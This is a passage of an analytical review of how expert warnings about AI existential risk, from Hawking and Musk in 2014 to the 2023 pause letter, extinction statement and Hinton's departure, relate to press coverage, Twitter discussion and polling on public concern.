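Russell had more authority on AI than the others who signed the May article, but the Huffington Post's headline four days later was about Hawking alone, as was most of the coverage that followed. Later descriptions also blur the difference in expertise. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* calls both Russell and Tegmark leading AI researchers, although Tegmark had made his name in cosmology.

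The press also focused on celebrities when they signed documents alongside specialists. Much of the coverage of the January 2015 letter led with Hawking and Musk, who were among the signatories least qualified to judge its technical content. In August 2017 *The Guardian* reported another letter, on autonomous weapons, under a headline about Musk leading 116 experts, most of them little-known founders of robotics and AI companies.

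Specialists with a less dramatic message did worse in the press. In January 2015 Nigel Shadbolt, a British AI researcher, told *The Guardian* that simple programs running on a huge scale could be dangerous without being intelligent, like the Ebola virus. Nerlich describes him as apparently a lone voice in an increasingly alarmist discussion. Shadbolt also used the phrase "existential risk", but a virus-like program is harder to picture than a vengeful machine.

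Fame decided who got the attention, but press coverage can't show whether it also persuaded anyone. A reader may open an article because Hawking is famous and believe it because he is a scientist.

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné posted on Twitter that Google's photo service had labelled pictures of a Black friend as gorillas. The post went viral, and Galanos treats it as one of the beginnings of a movement of researchers concerned with discrimination by AI systems. Alciné was a user reporting a harm he had seen, not a prominent expert, and Neri and Cozman thought that reports of this kind had mattered little.

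### An older fear

The experts of 2014 may have told the public nothing new. Nerlich found that the first British article to combine AI with the phrase "existential risk" appeared in October 2007. It was about a television series whose guests included Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. When Rees and his colleagues set up the Cambridge centre in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, a nickname that relied on readers already being familiar with the idea of murderous machines.

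Neri's 2021 book covers the futurists of the 1980s and 1990s as well as the fiction. According to course notes from UNC Charlotte, he defines a futurist as someone who presents imagined scenarios of the future to the public "in a nonfictional context". By that definition, Hawking and Musk were futurists too. Neri also quotes a writer of the late 1990s who asked whether machines were about to take over the world or whether the fear was a marketing ploy for an AI industry seeking investment, an accusation people still make today.

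According to notes on his book from UNC Charlotte, Neri holds that people ignore or play down messages that contradict what they already believe. An audience that had never met the idea that machines could exterminate humanity would then have been unlikely to accept a warning about it, and films may have prepared people to take Hawking seriously. On this view, the experts' influence depended on earlier fiction.

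*Book Review*, the blog post on Neri's book, describes how he contrasts Western fear of robots with Japanese affection for them, which he links to Shinto, the effects of the Second World War and strict immigration policies. If Hawking's warning spread as widely in Japan as in the West but frightened far fewer people there, the older culture would explain much of the difference. Neri and Cozman's tweet data could in principle have shown this, but nobody seems to have made the comparison. Broad explanations based on national culture are also easy to invent after the fact.

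### Thirty years of the New York Times

The best evidence on press coverage before 2014 comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). They collected every article the New York Times published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all. They kept the roughly 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or humans losing control of AI.

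The share of the newspaper's articles that mentioned AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009, five years before the change on Twitter. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control was more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s. Since the number of AI articles had also risen sharply, the number expressing this fear must have risen far more than threefold.

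These figures are based on little data. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could change the annual share a lot. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. At the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be wrong. A stricter rule would have avoided these mistakes but missed about two-fifths of the real cases.

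To check whether the newspaper reflected a wider public, they also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it over every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Fear of losing control followed a similar path there, which makes it less likely that the trend was specific to one newsroom. The comparison doesn't show whether the newspaper or Reddit changed first, because Reddit users read and discuss newspapers.

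Fast and Horvitz also didn't test for a break in 2014, so their study can't show how much of the increase in fear came before Hawking and Musk spoke. Hawking and Musk caused some of the increase. A 2015 passage that the study quotes explains what leads "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry". Another, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. It came from coverage of a meeting at Asilomar, in California, that Horvitz had helped to organise. A front-page story about the meeting appeared just before AI coverage began to climb. Fast and Horvitz mention the story as a possible cause of the climb, alongside the revival of neural networks, the technique behind most later progress in AI, but they say that the true cause is unclear.

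The specialists who met in 2009 discussed loss of control and made the front page, but they were mostly reassuring. According to Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, the newspaper summed up their view as "a long way from Hal". In 2014, physicists and entrepreneurs raised the same subject without offering similar reassurance.

### Which relation the record fits

None of the four relations fits everything, but selection by the press explains the most. Reporters chose among people who had something alarming to say, and they preferred famous ones. The warnings predated 2014. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* in 2000 on the dangers of robots and other technologies. Rees wrote a book in 2003 about threats to human survival, and Russell raised the risks of AI at a major conference in 2013, a year before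 his article with Hawking. The press also featured different people over time while the subject stayed the same. Kurzweil vanished from Nerlich's British articles after 2007, and Musk appeared much more often from 2015.

The press had more occasions to quote Hawking, Musk and Gates because AI was improving and reporters were writing about it more. Neural networks had begun to win image recognition competitions in 2012, and in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, which later built AlphaGo Zero and had Musk as an early investor. Musk was reacting to developments that other people were also reading about, so some of what looks like his influence may be the effect of the technology.

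Experts probably did draw attention to at least one danger, extinction. The growth in AI coverage since 2009 would not by itself have turned conversation towards extinction rather than jobs or surveillance, and Hawking and Musk supplied that emphasis. However, when Nerlich searched English-language news for AI together with "existential risk", the clear increase began around 2017, not 2014. "Existential risk" is a specialist's term, and a story headlined "AI could end mankind" might not contain it, which may account for some of the gap.

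There is almost no evidence on whether these warnings raised public concern about AI. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 British poll in which one in three people thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity, but they note that no pollster had asked such questions repeatedly over time. Without a 2013 poll that asked the same question, we can't tell whether Hawking had frightened these people or they were already worried, perhaps because of films such as *The Terminator*.

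## How experts and other users discuss AI on Twitter and X

Newspapers reported what Hawking and Musk said about AI but very little of how readers responded. On Twitter, anyone could answer an expert directly, and each reply is dated and linked to the post it answers. These replies should show whether people accepted what experts said, argued with it or changed the subject. Few researchers have examined them. Their studies cover professors, engineers and students who post about AI rather than the celebrities of 2014, and most of these users have far smaller audiences.

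### General and expert accounts in 2017

Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017), in *Tweeting AI*, compared general Twitter users with AI experts. For the general group, they collected tweets tagged #ai or #artificialintelligence, and added #machinelearning and #bigdata because these often appeared alongside the first two. After removing duplicates, they had about 200,000 tweets by 33,000 users, all from February 2017. For the expert group, they listed 100 AI experts by hand and searched the accounts those people followed. An account qualified if its biography used AI vocabulary, such as "vision" or "researcher", and no words about politics, business or the news media, such as "reporter" or "marketing". They found 9,851 experts this way. About 35% worked in industry, 10% were academics and 6% were students, and the researchers could not classify the rest.

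The general users were not very representative of the public. The most common occupations in their biographies included manager, entrepreneur, consultant and founder, and people who tag a tweet #bigdata often want customers to find it. This is closer to comparing people who sell AI with people who build it than comparing the public with experts.

To measure emotion, Manikonda and Kambhampati used LIWC, a program that counts how many words in a text belong to categories such as positive or negative emotion. Both groups were more positive than negative about AI, and the pair concluded that experts were the more negative group. Their own figures make this less straightforward:

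| | General users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion index | 0.82 | 3.25 |
| Negative emotion index | 0.248 | 0.60 |
| Positive divided by negative | 3.3 | 5.4 |

Experts used more positive and more negative emotional language than general users. They scored four times as high on positive emotion and more than twice as high on negative emotion, so their ratio of negative to positive emotion was lower.

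Both groups used few negative words. LIWC normally reports the percentage of words in a category, and tweets in both groups averaged about 11 words. If the scores here are percentages, experts used one negative word in roughly every 15 tweets and general users one in every 37. Some of those words may have nothing to do with fear. In machine learning, "loss" is the quantity a program learns to minimise, and word-counting software like LIWC could easily classify it as sadness. Some positive words may likewise have nothing to do with optimism about AI, since experts tweeted a lot about conferences and talks, where people congratulate one another.

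The two groups also discussed different topics. The largest topic among general users was the effect of automation on the future (37% of their AI tweets), while the largest among experts was the technical side of building AI systems (25%). Manikonda and Kambhampati call automation the general users' predominant concern, but they seem to mean interest more than worry, since the topic's typical words include "business" and "improve" as well as "jobs". Either way, these users were not mostly discussing extinction two years after Hawking's BBC interview. This fits poorly with Neri and Cozman's conclusion that people mostly saw AI risk as existential, although that study covered tweets that link AI with risk rather than tweets about AI in general.

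Experts did talk about killer robots. In their tweets, the words that appeared in similar contexts to "robots" included "killer", "toy" and "tropes". The word "tropes" suggests that some were discussing the cliché rather than the danger. In general users' tweets, the words that appeared in similar contexts included "rogue", "humanoid" and "hacking".

Manikonda and Kambhampati also conclude that experts' tweets spread faster. Expert tweets averaged 3.28 retweets and general tweets 1.5. But experts had more followers, which would produce this gap even if nobody cared about their expertise. They also report that 72% of experts' tweets had at least one retweet and that the median number of retweets was zero, which can't both be true if the figures describe the same tweets.

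### Replies to experts after ChatGPT

Hara, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, examined what experts and other users said to each other, which the 2017 comparison did not. They started from an existing collection of posts that named ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney or one of several similar products. They kept posts by users whose profiles included the word "scientist", "researcher" or "professor", then collected the replies. Between ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 23 June 2023, they found 50,487 posts by 15,291 experts and 36,315 replies by 26,878 users, an average of less than one reply per post.

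Few of these experts specialised in AI. When a program sorted their profiles by vocabulary, AI scientists made up 15% and other computer scientists 12%. The researchers labelled the largest group, at 17.9%, legal experts, but that label is doubtful because "law" was only one of the group's ten typical words, and most of the others, such as "university", "associate" and "assistant", would suit almost any academic. Another 13.5% were hobbyists, with profiles full of words like "husband", "music" and "dad". Still, the overall results resemble Galanos's account of the press, where much of the expert talk about AI came from people with expertise in other fields.

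The same kind of program sorted the posts and replies into topics. Experts wrote most about AI in education (22.4%), the use of generative AI in general (18.4%) and computer code (17.6%). The replies were mostly about AI models (32.8%) and education (25.5%). No topic in either list concerned extinction or danger, and neither "risk" nor "danger" appears among the typical words of any topic, even though the period includes the open letters of spring 2023. The method partly explains this. Posts saying that AI might kill everyone were not collected unless they named a product, and a program that divides 50,000 posts into seven topics will hide a less common theme. But fear of extinction was evidently not a leading subject among people discussing actual products. *ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 368,359 tweets from the chatbot's first deployment,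 likewise describes concerns about generative AI as having moved from the theoretical to the practical.

To find out what people were doing in these exchanges, Hara and colleagues drew a random sample of 99 expert posts with at least three replies each, together with 901 replies. They gave each post and reply a role from a list first developed for online arguments about childhood vaccination. Two people coded a fifth of the sample separately and agreed closely.

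| Role | What the writer does | Expert posts | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge shaper | Sets out their own knowledge | 26% | 2% |
| Helper | Gathers information for others | 22% | 5% |
| Judge | Assesses whether information is right | 16% | 5% |
| Seeker | Asks a question | 14% | 2% |
| Reactor | Reacts without adding content | 10% | 17% |
| Connector | Links to other threads or accounts | 7% | 9% |
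| Corrector | Points out an error | 2% | 7% |
| Facilitator | Presses people for fuller information | 1% | 9% |
| Supporter | Backs a position already expressed | 1% | 10% |
| Mover | Shifts the talk to a neighbouring subject | 0% | 15% |
| Distractor | Trolls or interrupts | 0% | 10% |

The remaining 7% of replies were in other languages or conveyed nothing the coders could identify.

Only about one reply in ten supported a position, so the public did not simply adopt the experts' views. Some of those replies may have supported another commenter rather than the expert. Corrections were nearly as common as support, and changes of subject were more common than either. When one expert raised the idea of listing ChatGPT as a co-author of a paper, a user objected that a program can't take responsibility for the contents and asked whether the expert also credited the spellchecker.

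The experts asked questions six times as often as the people replying to them. One asked whether colleagues would let ChatGPT write the first draft of a manuscript. Asking made sense, because in the first months after ChatGPT's release a law professor may have had no more experience with it than a keen student.

Hara and colleagues conclude that the public had become co-producers of knowledge alongside the experts. This goes a bit far, since only 2% of replies shared the writer's own knowledge. The contrast between the two columns also arises partly from comparing opening posts with replies. An opening post can hardly change the subject of a discussion that hasn't started, and people who want to make a long argument will usually write a post and not a reply. The researchers also don't describe removing experts from the repliers, so the person who brought up the spellchecker may well have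 been an expert too.

Engagement varied with role. Replies that corrected something got about 2.4 times as many likes as the baseline (the model's coefficient was 0.87, and $e^{0.87} \approx 2.4$), and supportive replies got about twice as many. Other users therefore rewarded correction at least as well as agreement. Among experts, helpers and judges did best, with more likes and reposts, and only helpers drew significantly more replies.

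Experts who corrected errors got fewer likes, which Hara and colleagues attribute to the technical nature of the corrections. The sample contained only two such posts, so the difference is probably due to chance. Hara and colleagues also did not control for follower counts, which they acknowledge could skew the results. If helpful experts tend to have large followings, the model would overestimate how much helpfulness increases likes.

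### Survey answers beside posts

People who reply to professors on X are an unusual group, so it helps to check posts against surveys. Kouloukoui and colleagues used their 2018 survey, a second survey of 1,000 people in 2021, and about 7.5 million tweets from the same period. The surveys and tweets broadly agreed, as both showed people associating AI with danger. In the surveys, 89% saw a risk of changes to people's work, 87% a risk to privacy, 87% a risk of cyberattacks, 86% a risk that services would become less human, and 82% a risk of job losses. Only 12% trusted the government to manage cybersecurity.

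The posts added ethical worries and the use of algorithms, which together formed what the researchers call a "threat cloud". The survey figures are about jobs, services and personal data, while the posts were more about how AI makes decisions and whether it should. Extinction is not a main theme of either in the researchers' summary. It is hard to say which source showed more worry, because the survey gives percentages of respondents and the analysis of posts gives a cluster of themes. The populations may also differ, because the 2018 survey appears to be one that CIRANO, a Montreal research centre, ran in Quebec that April, and 7.5 million tweets about AI is far more than people in Quebec are likely to have written.

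The Quebec results also show that surveys are an imperfect standard. *Baromètre CIRANO 2018 Étude de cas sur l'intelligence artificielle* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018) reports that 53% of 1,013 respondents thought AI would cost many workers their jobs. The later paper's figure of 82% may come from a different question or from counting people who "moderately" agreed. Only 17% expected to lose their own job, and 35% said that AI worried them. CIRANO described Quebecers as more curious than worried. The same people can therefore look alarmed or relaxed, depending on whether a report focuses on the risks they recognise or on how worried they say they are. The definition of AI that respondents read may also have made them calmer, since its examples included smart watches and heating controlled by phone.

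Surveys and social media posts about AI in medicine have shown opposite trends. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports growing scepticism in a survey repeated from 2022 to 2024. It contrasts this with an earlier analysis of social media, which found increasingly positive sentiment about AI in medical imaging from 2019 to 2024. The subjects differ somewhat, and the people who post about medical imaging may include many radiologists and companies that sell the software. But a researcher who looked only at the posts would have reported that opinion was improving.

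### Why people pass on a warning

Most replies don't endorse an expert's view, so an expert's influence may depend more on people who share the message. An experiment by Alex Kirkpatrick, Jay Hmielowski and Amanda Boyd, published in 2022, examined what makes people share. Participants read a story saying that AI would affect either "your income" or "economies everywhere", according to the University of Florida's *How the Perceived Economic Risk of Workplace AI Affects Sharing*.

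Readers of the story about economies everywhere felt that AI was more relevant to them personally than readers of the story about their own income did. Construal-level theory, which deals with how near or distant things seem to people, predicts the opposite, according to Kirkpatrick's *Communicating Proximity*, a 2022 dissertation that describes what appears to be the same experiment. People who found AI more relevant saw greater economic risk, and people who saw greater risk were more willing to share the story. The University of Florida's *Study* (2022) says that people share when they think a danger is severe and think themselves "susceptible", and suggests that sharing is a way of helping others by warning them.

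The study randomized only which story people read. The links from relevance to risk and from risk to sharing are correlations between answers, and someone who already loves talking about AI might score high on all three measures. Effects that pass through several steps also tend to be small, because their sizes multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the society-wide story raises felt relevance by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, each point of relevance goes with 0.5 points more perceived risk, and each point of risk goes with 0.4 points more willingness to share. The story then raises willingness to share by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06 points. It is also easier to report willingness in a questionnaire than to share a story on one's own account, where friends and employers can see it.

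Warnings about extinction fit part of this pattern because they describe an extremely severe threat to everyone. It is less certain that people feel personally susceptible to extinction, and a lost income is much easier to imagine. The experiment did not test whether it matters who gives the warning, which would require varying the speaker.

People share news about AI out of enthusiasm as well as fear. *Who shares about AI?* (Kirkpatrick, Boyd and Hmielowski, 2025) reports a November 2020 survey of 567 American adults. Those who saw more about AI in the media tended to feel more affected by it and to expect it to perform better, and people with these attitudes shared more about it. An enthusiast might even share a scientist's warning because it makes the technology sound powerful.

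### Transmission, argument or selection

Replies to experts' warnings look much more like argument than adoption of the expert's view. They somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because people who agree with a post usually like it or say nothing, while people who object write a reply. Expert helpers and judges did well in likes and reposts, which is consistent with many readers quietly accepting what they read. But nobody measured the same users' opinions before and after they read the posts, so this remains a guess. There is even less evidence about fear, since these conversations were mostly about essays, code and search engines.

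Experts with more followers reach more people whatever they say, and when an expert's post draws no replies, researchers have no conversation to study. In France, Tsimpoukis found that digital companies and government narratives strongly influenced how the national press, X and Facebook presented AI, while other groups dissented, for instance on facial recognition. The discussion there was not shaped mainly by worried scientists.

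Experts and other users also influenced each other within the conversations. Experts asked questions, and users corrected them and steered them to other subjects. Neri and Cozman's account of how experts influence the public leaves out this influence of users on experts.

### Repeating the studies after 2023

A better study would follow the same users over time, record which warnings appeared in their feeds and see whether their later posts changed. That was difficult even when Twitter gave researchers more access to its data. A download limit left Manikonda and Kambhampati with only one month of general tweets. Hara and colleagues collected the replies they studied through a free programme for academics. In its last years, the programme let approved researchers download up to 10 million posts a month, including old ones.

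After free access to Twitter data ended in 2023, one of the paid plans that replaced it cost $5,000 a month for a million posts. On that plan, collecting the 7.5 million tweets that Kouloukoui and colleagues analysed would take eight months and cost $40,000. The roughly 87,000 posts and replies that Hara and colleagues studied would fit into one month, but only because other researchers had already built the larger collection from which they were drawn.

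Sharing data helps only partly. Kouloukoui and colleagues have deposited replication data in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so others may be able to check their analysis. But Twitter's rules generally allowed researchers to publish large collections only as lists of post ID numbers. Anyone who wants the text must now pay to download each post again, and cannot download posts that have been deleted.

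European researchers can also seek data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data for work on systemic risks in the Union. A study of how people talk about AI would have to address such risks to qualify. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X partly for obstructing this access.

Even with enough money and the legal right to collect the data, researchers could not recreate the old conditions. Many academics left Twitter or used it less after Musk bought it in October 2022, so a search today for profiles containing "professor" would find a different set of professors, probably with different views. Musk also now owns the platform where researchers would measure the effect of his warnings about AI.

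## The open letters and Hinton's resignation in 2023

Newspapers began covering the risk of human extinction from AI while Twitter users were arguing with professors about essays and code. Between late March and the end of May 2023, researchers and company heads issued two open letters on the dangers of AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most celebrated scientists, left Google so that he could talk about them. Several of these people had built the technology, unlike Hawking and Musk, who gave their warnings in 2014. If expert warnings can raise public concern about AI, the effect should be visible in these ten weeks.

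### A letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and said they were in an "out-of-control race" to build minds that nobody, including their makers, could reliably control.

The institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before, and then let anyone add their name. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the total at more than 50,000 in under two months. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives a lower figure, over 33,700, and calls all the signatories experts, which can't be right because anyone could sign. Either figure measures attention, since signing an online letter takes a minute and people may sign because they are worried or because they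 dislike OpenAI.

Struckman and Kupiec describe an explosive reaction in which nearly every argument for and against the letter appeared within weeks. On 29 March, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an early rebuttal, accusing the institute of ignoring real risks in favour of science fiction.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks had made much of modern AI possible. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google at 75 and was worried about where the technology was going. Hinton denied on Twitter the same day that he had left to criticise the company. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved responsibly. His departure therefore did not quite fit Kasperson and colleagues' description of an alarming resignation on grounds of conscience.

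Hinton had warned about both misinformation and existential risk, but newspapers emphasized different ones. *The Guardian*'s headline mentioned misinformation, while Nerlich cites an article in *The Independent* from the same day on the existential risk of robotic intelligence.

It is hard to say how much attention Hinton drew. On 8 June Nerlich found more than 2,000 English-language news articles since 2005 that combined AI with "existential risk", about 200 of them British. She says the discussion exploded in 2023, with Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and ChatGPT as new players. But her total covers 18 years, so it doesn't show how many articles were due to Hinton. He also broke the news of his resignation through a newspaper, so his reach is harder to estimate than that of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post in September 2026 had a view count.

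### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of academics and executives signed it, among them Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement proposed no remedy, people who had disagreed about the pause could agree on it. According to Nerlich, the Center's own list of dangers also included AI-designed weapons, misinformation, the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on machines, none of which appeared in the statement.

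The clearest evidence of attention is in Google searches. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, charted worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked in late May 2023, which they attribute to the statement. Search interest had started from a very low base, and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park that November barely affected it. The data come from Google Trends, which reports searches on a relative scale, so the peak could represent a modest number of people. People curious about Hinton probably searched for his name instead.

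Politicians reacted before pollsters could have measured any change in public opinion. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said within days that people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted to reassure them. He seems to have inferred public worry from the coverage. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center's warning in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Both cases suggest that a warning can produce secondary effects without first changing what the public thinks.

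### Did people become more worried?

In spring 2023, the polling company YouGov began asking Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) shows that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned on 3 April. On 20 November, after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, an article on the marketing website MarketingProfs, includes a result from late 2024, and YouGov (2025) includes two more.

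| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

A fall of three points in 2023 is close to what chance could produce with samples of this size. But concern clearly did not rise between April and November, although Hinton's departure, the statement and the Bletchley summit all happened in that time. It dropped another seven points over the following year.

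These polls can't show whether the pause letter affected public worry about AI, because YouGov started asking after newspapers had covered the letter. They can't show whether ChatGPT's release did either, because people had been using it for four months by then. If worry jumped in the winter of 2022–23, the first American figure already includes the jump.

British data go back further, to 2016. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), respondents picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause gained between February 2022 and 2023. Support for government contingency plans against threats from AI rose by 20 points to 64%. This is the best evidence that events in the period changed how people saw the danger.

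The YouGov surveys provide little evidence of who changed public opinion. YouGov's article names both ChatGPT and the extinction statement as background. But the latest survey came 15 months after February 2022, which would be May 2023, so some or all of the respondents may have answered before the statement appeared. ChatGPT's release, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure all came during those 15 months. The experts were also reacting to the products. Struckman and Kupiec quote Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announcing "a race starts today" as he launched a search engine that ran on OpenAI's technology, and the pause letter was a response to that race.

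The British respondents also had not become more pessimistic overall. The share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten, and AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Since people could choose only three causes, some may have replaced a fading worry with AI. When YouGov asked Britons what first came to mind about AI, 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% its everyday effects, such as on jobs.

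In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This is consistent with the idea that using the tools made people anxious, but the difference may be partly due to age. Young people were twice as likely to be concerned as people over 64, and they presumably use the tools more. Concern was also ten points lower by the end of 2024, although far more people were using chatbots by then.

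### What agreement with a warning measures

The earliest poll drew complaints of priming because respondents read about a possible pause and "profound risks to society" before saying how concerned they were. YouGov responded with a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from 7 to 11 April. It asked about extinction before mentioning a pause, let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity (10% did), and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. The share who were concerned was again 46%.

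The second poll had a different problem. Only 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity must also fear the end of humanity. YouGov explains this as the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the broader event that includes it. Naming a cause makes people more concerned, so the levels of concern in these polls are less reliable than changes over time.

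The second poll also included a small experiment on the authority of the letter. YouGov randomly divided respondents into three groups and asked each whether it supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development:

| What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57% | 22% |
| That over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause | 61% | 19% |
| The leaders' call and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

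Mentioning the technology leaders raised support for a pause by four points, and also mentioning their critics lowered it by one. With roughly 330 people per group, a difference of seven points could be due to chance, so the experiment can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Most people supported a pause without being told that any expert did, but they might have picked up the idea from coverage of the letter, published about two weeks earlier.

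After the second letter, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans on 2 and 3 June whether they agreed with the extinction sentence. According to its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. When asked why, about 23% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 9% thought that humans would keep AI under control. Others said that AI was not a threat yet, or that other dangers were more pressing.

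So more than half the public endorsed the experts' sentence within days. But people could agree with it on first reading, without having heard of the statement or changed their minds about anything. They could also agree without thinking extinction likely, since someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably treat it as a priority.

### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know whether the people who signed the pause letter believed it. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They got 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke to 21 signatories, who ranged from retired professors to company heads.

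Almost none of these signatories had expected a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the letter's apocalyptic outlook. They signed to give companies an excuse to be cautious, to prod regulators, or to get the public to pay attention. The psychiatry professor Peter Reiner hoped that the letter would give companies "some cover" for moving slowly.

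Their own worries were mostly about the present or near future, including convincing falsehoods, emotional attachment to chatbots, better phishing emails, lost jobs, low pay for data labelers, and the growing power of a few companies. Vardi said that doomsday was "not upon us" and that a clear and present danger came first. The programmer James Koppel, by contrast, feared extinction above all and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

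This means that many signatories agreed with the critics who accused them of ignoring real risks, but the public had little chance to notice. Struckman and Kupiec write that only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, became known for their opinions, while reporters and readers treated the rest as generic supporters. The press needed the long list of experts to make the letter credible, but it used their credibility to support the views of two famous men. Editors chose whom to quote, but the institute had already written the letter and chosen to ask about losing control of civilisation, so a reporter who led with that question was describing the letter accurately.

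Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge weaknesses in their interviews. They wrote the paper for a university course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute. Signatories with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, after the letter had been mocked as science fiction for a month, so some signatories may have played down fears they had felt in March.

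### Does the alarm serve the industry?

Some critics think AI companies benefited from warnings that seemed to go against their interests. Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In 1953, tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives have a new strategy of exaggerating future dangers, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

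As evidence, Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused. He also compares it with Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. He sees that promotion as a way to block a high-speed railway in California. He notes that von der Leyen, moments after warning of extinction, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and used it.

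Some philosophers have made a related argument using Jürgen Habermas's distinction between speaking to reach an understanding and speaking to get one's way. They doubt that machines with human-level intelligence are possible, and see talk of extinction as a bid for influence that draws money and research away from existing harms. In October 2023, more than a hundred civil society groups complained to Sunak that industry voices were dominating the debate before the Bletchley summit.

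The critics' strongest example is Musk, who registered his AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed a letter asking its competitors to stop. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Kayser-Bril says older government documents never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI, but the White House report of 2016 did discuss superintelligent machines. He also says von der Leyen was pushing to weaken the European Union's AI Act within months of her speech, but the Union agreed on the Act that December, and the Commission did not propose delaying parts of it until late 2025.

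The signatories' reasons are hard to reconcile with a lobbying campaign. None of those Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that AI could be left entirely to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed because he wanted regulators to act, and complained that large companies were making fortunes from publicly funded science. Vardi and two others raised the idea of controlling advanced AI like nuclear or biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety later helped draft a California bill that would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

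Most of the people interviewed were academics, though, and they had signed the March letter. Their sincerity does not establish the motives of the three company heads who signed in May. The more interesting part of the charge is that a debate about extinction might crowd out discussion of discrimination even if everyone in it means well. Researchers have since tested this in experiments with extinction headlines, but any crowding out should also be visible in news coverage.

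### Which dangers the press covers

Extinction doesn't seem to have dominated news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes all three events. They started with 1.2 million links, kept those from national news outlets with a political bias rating, and downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the articles that described effects of AI and summarise every negative effect. This gave 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles, about three per article.

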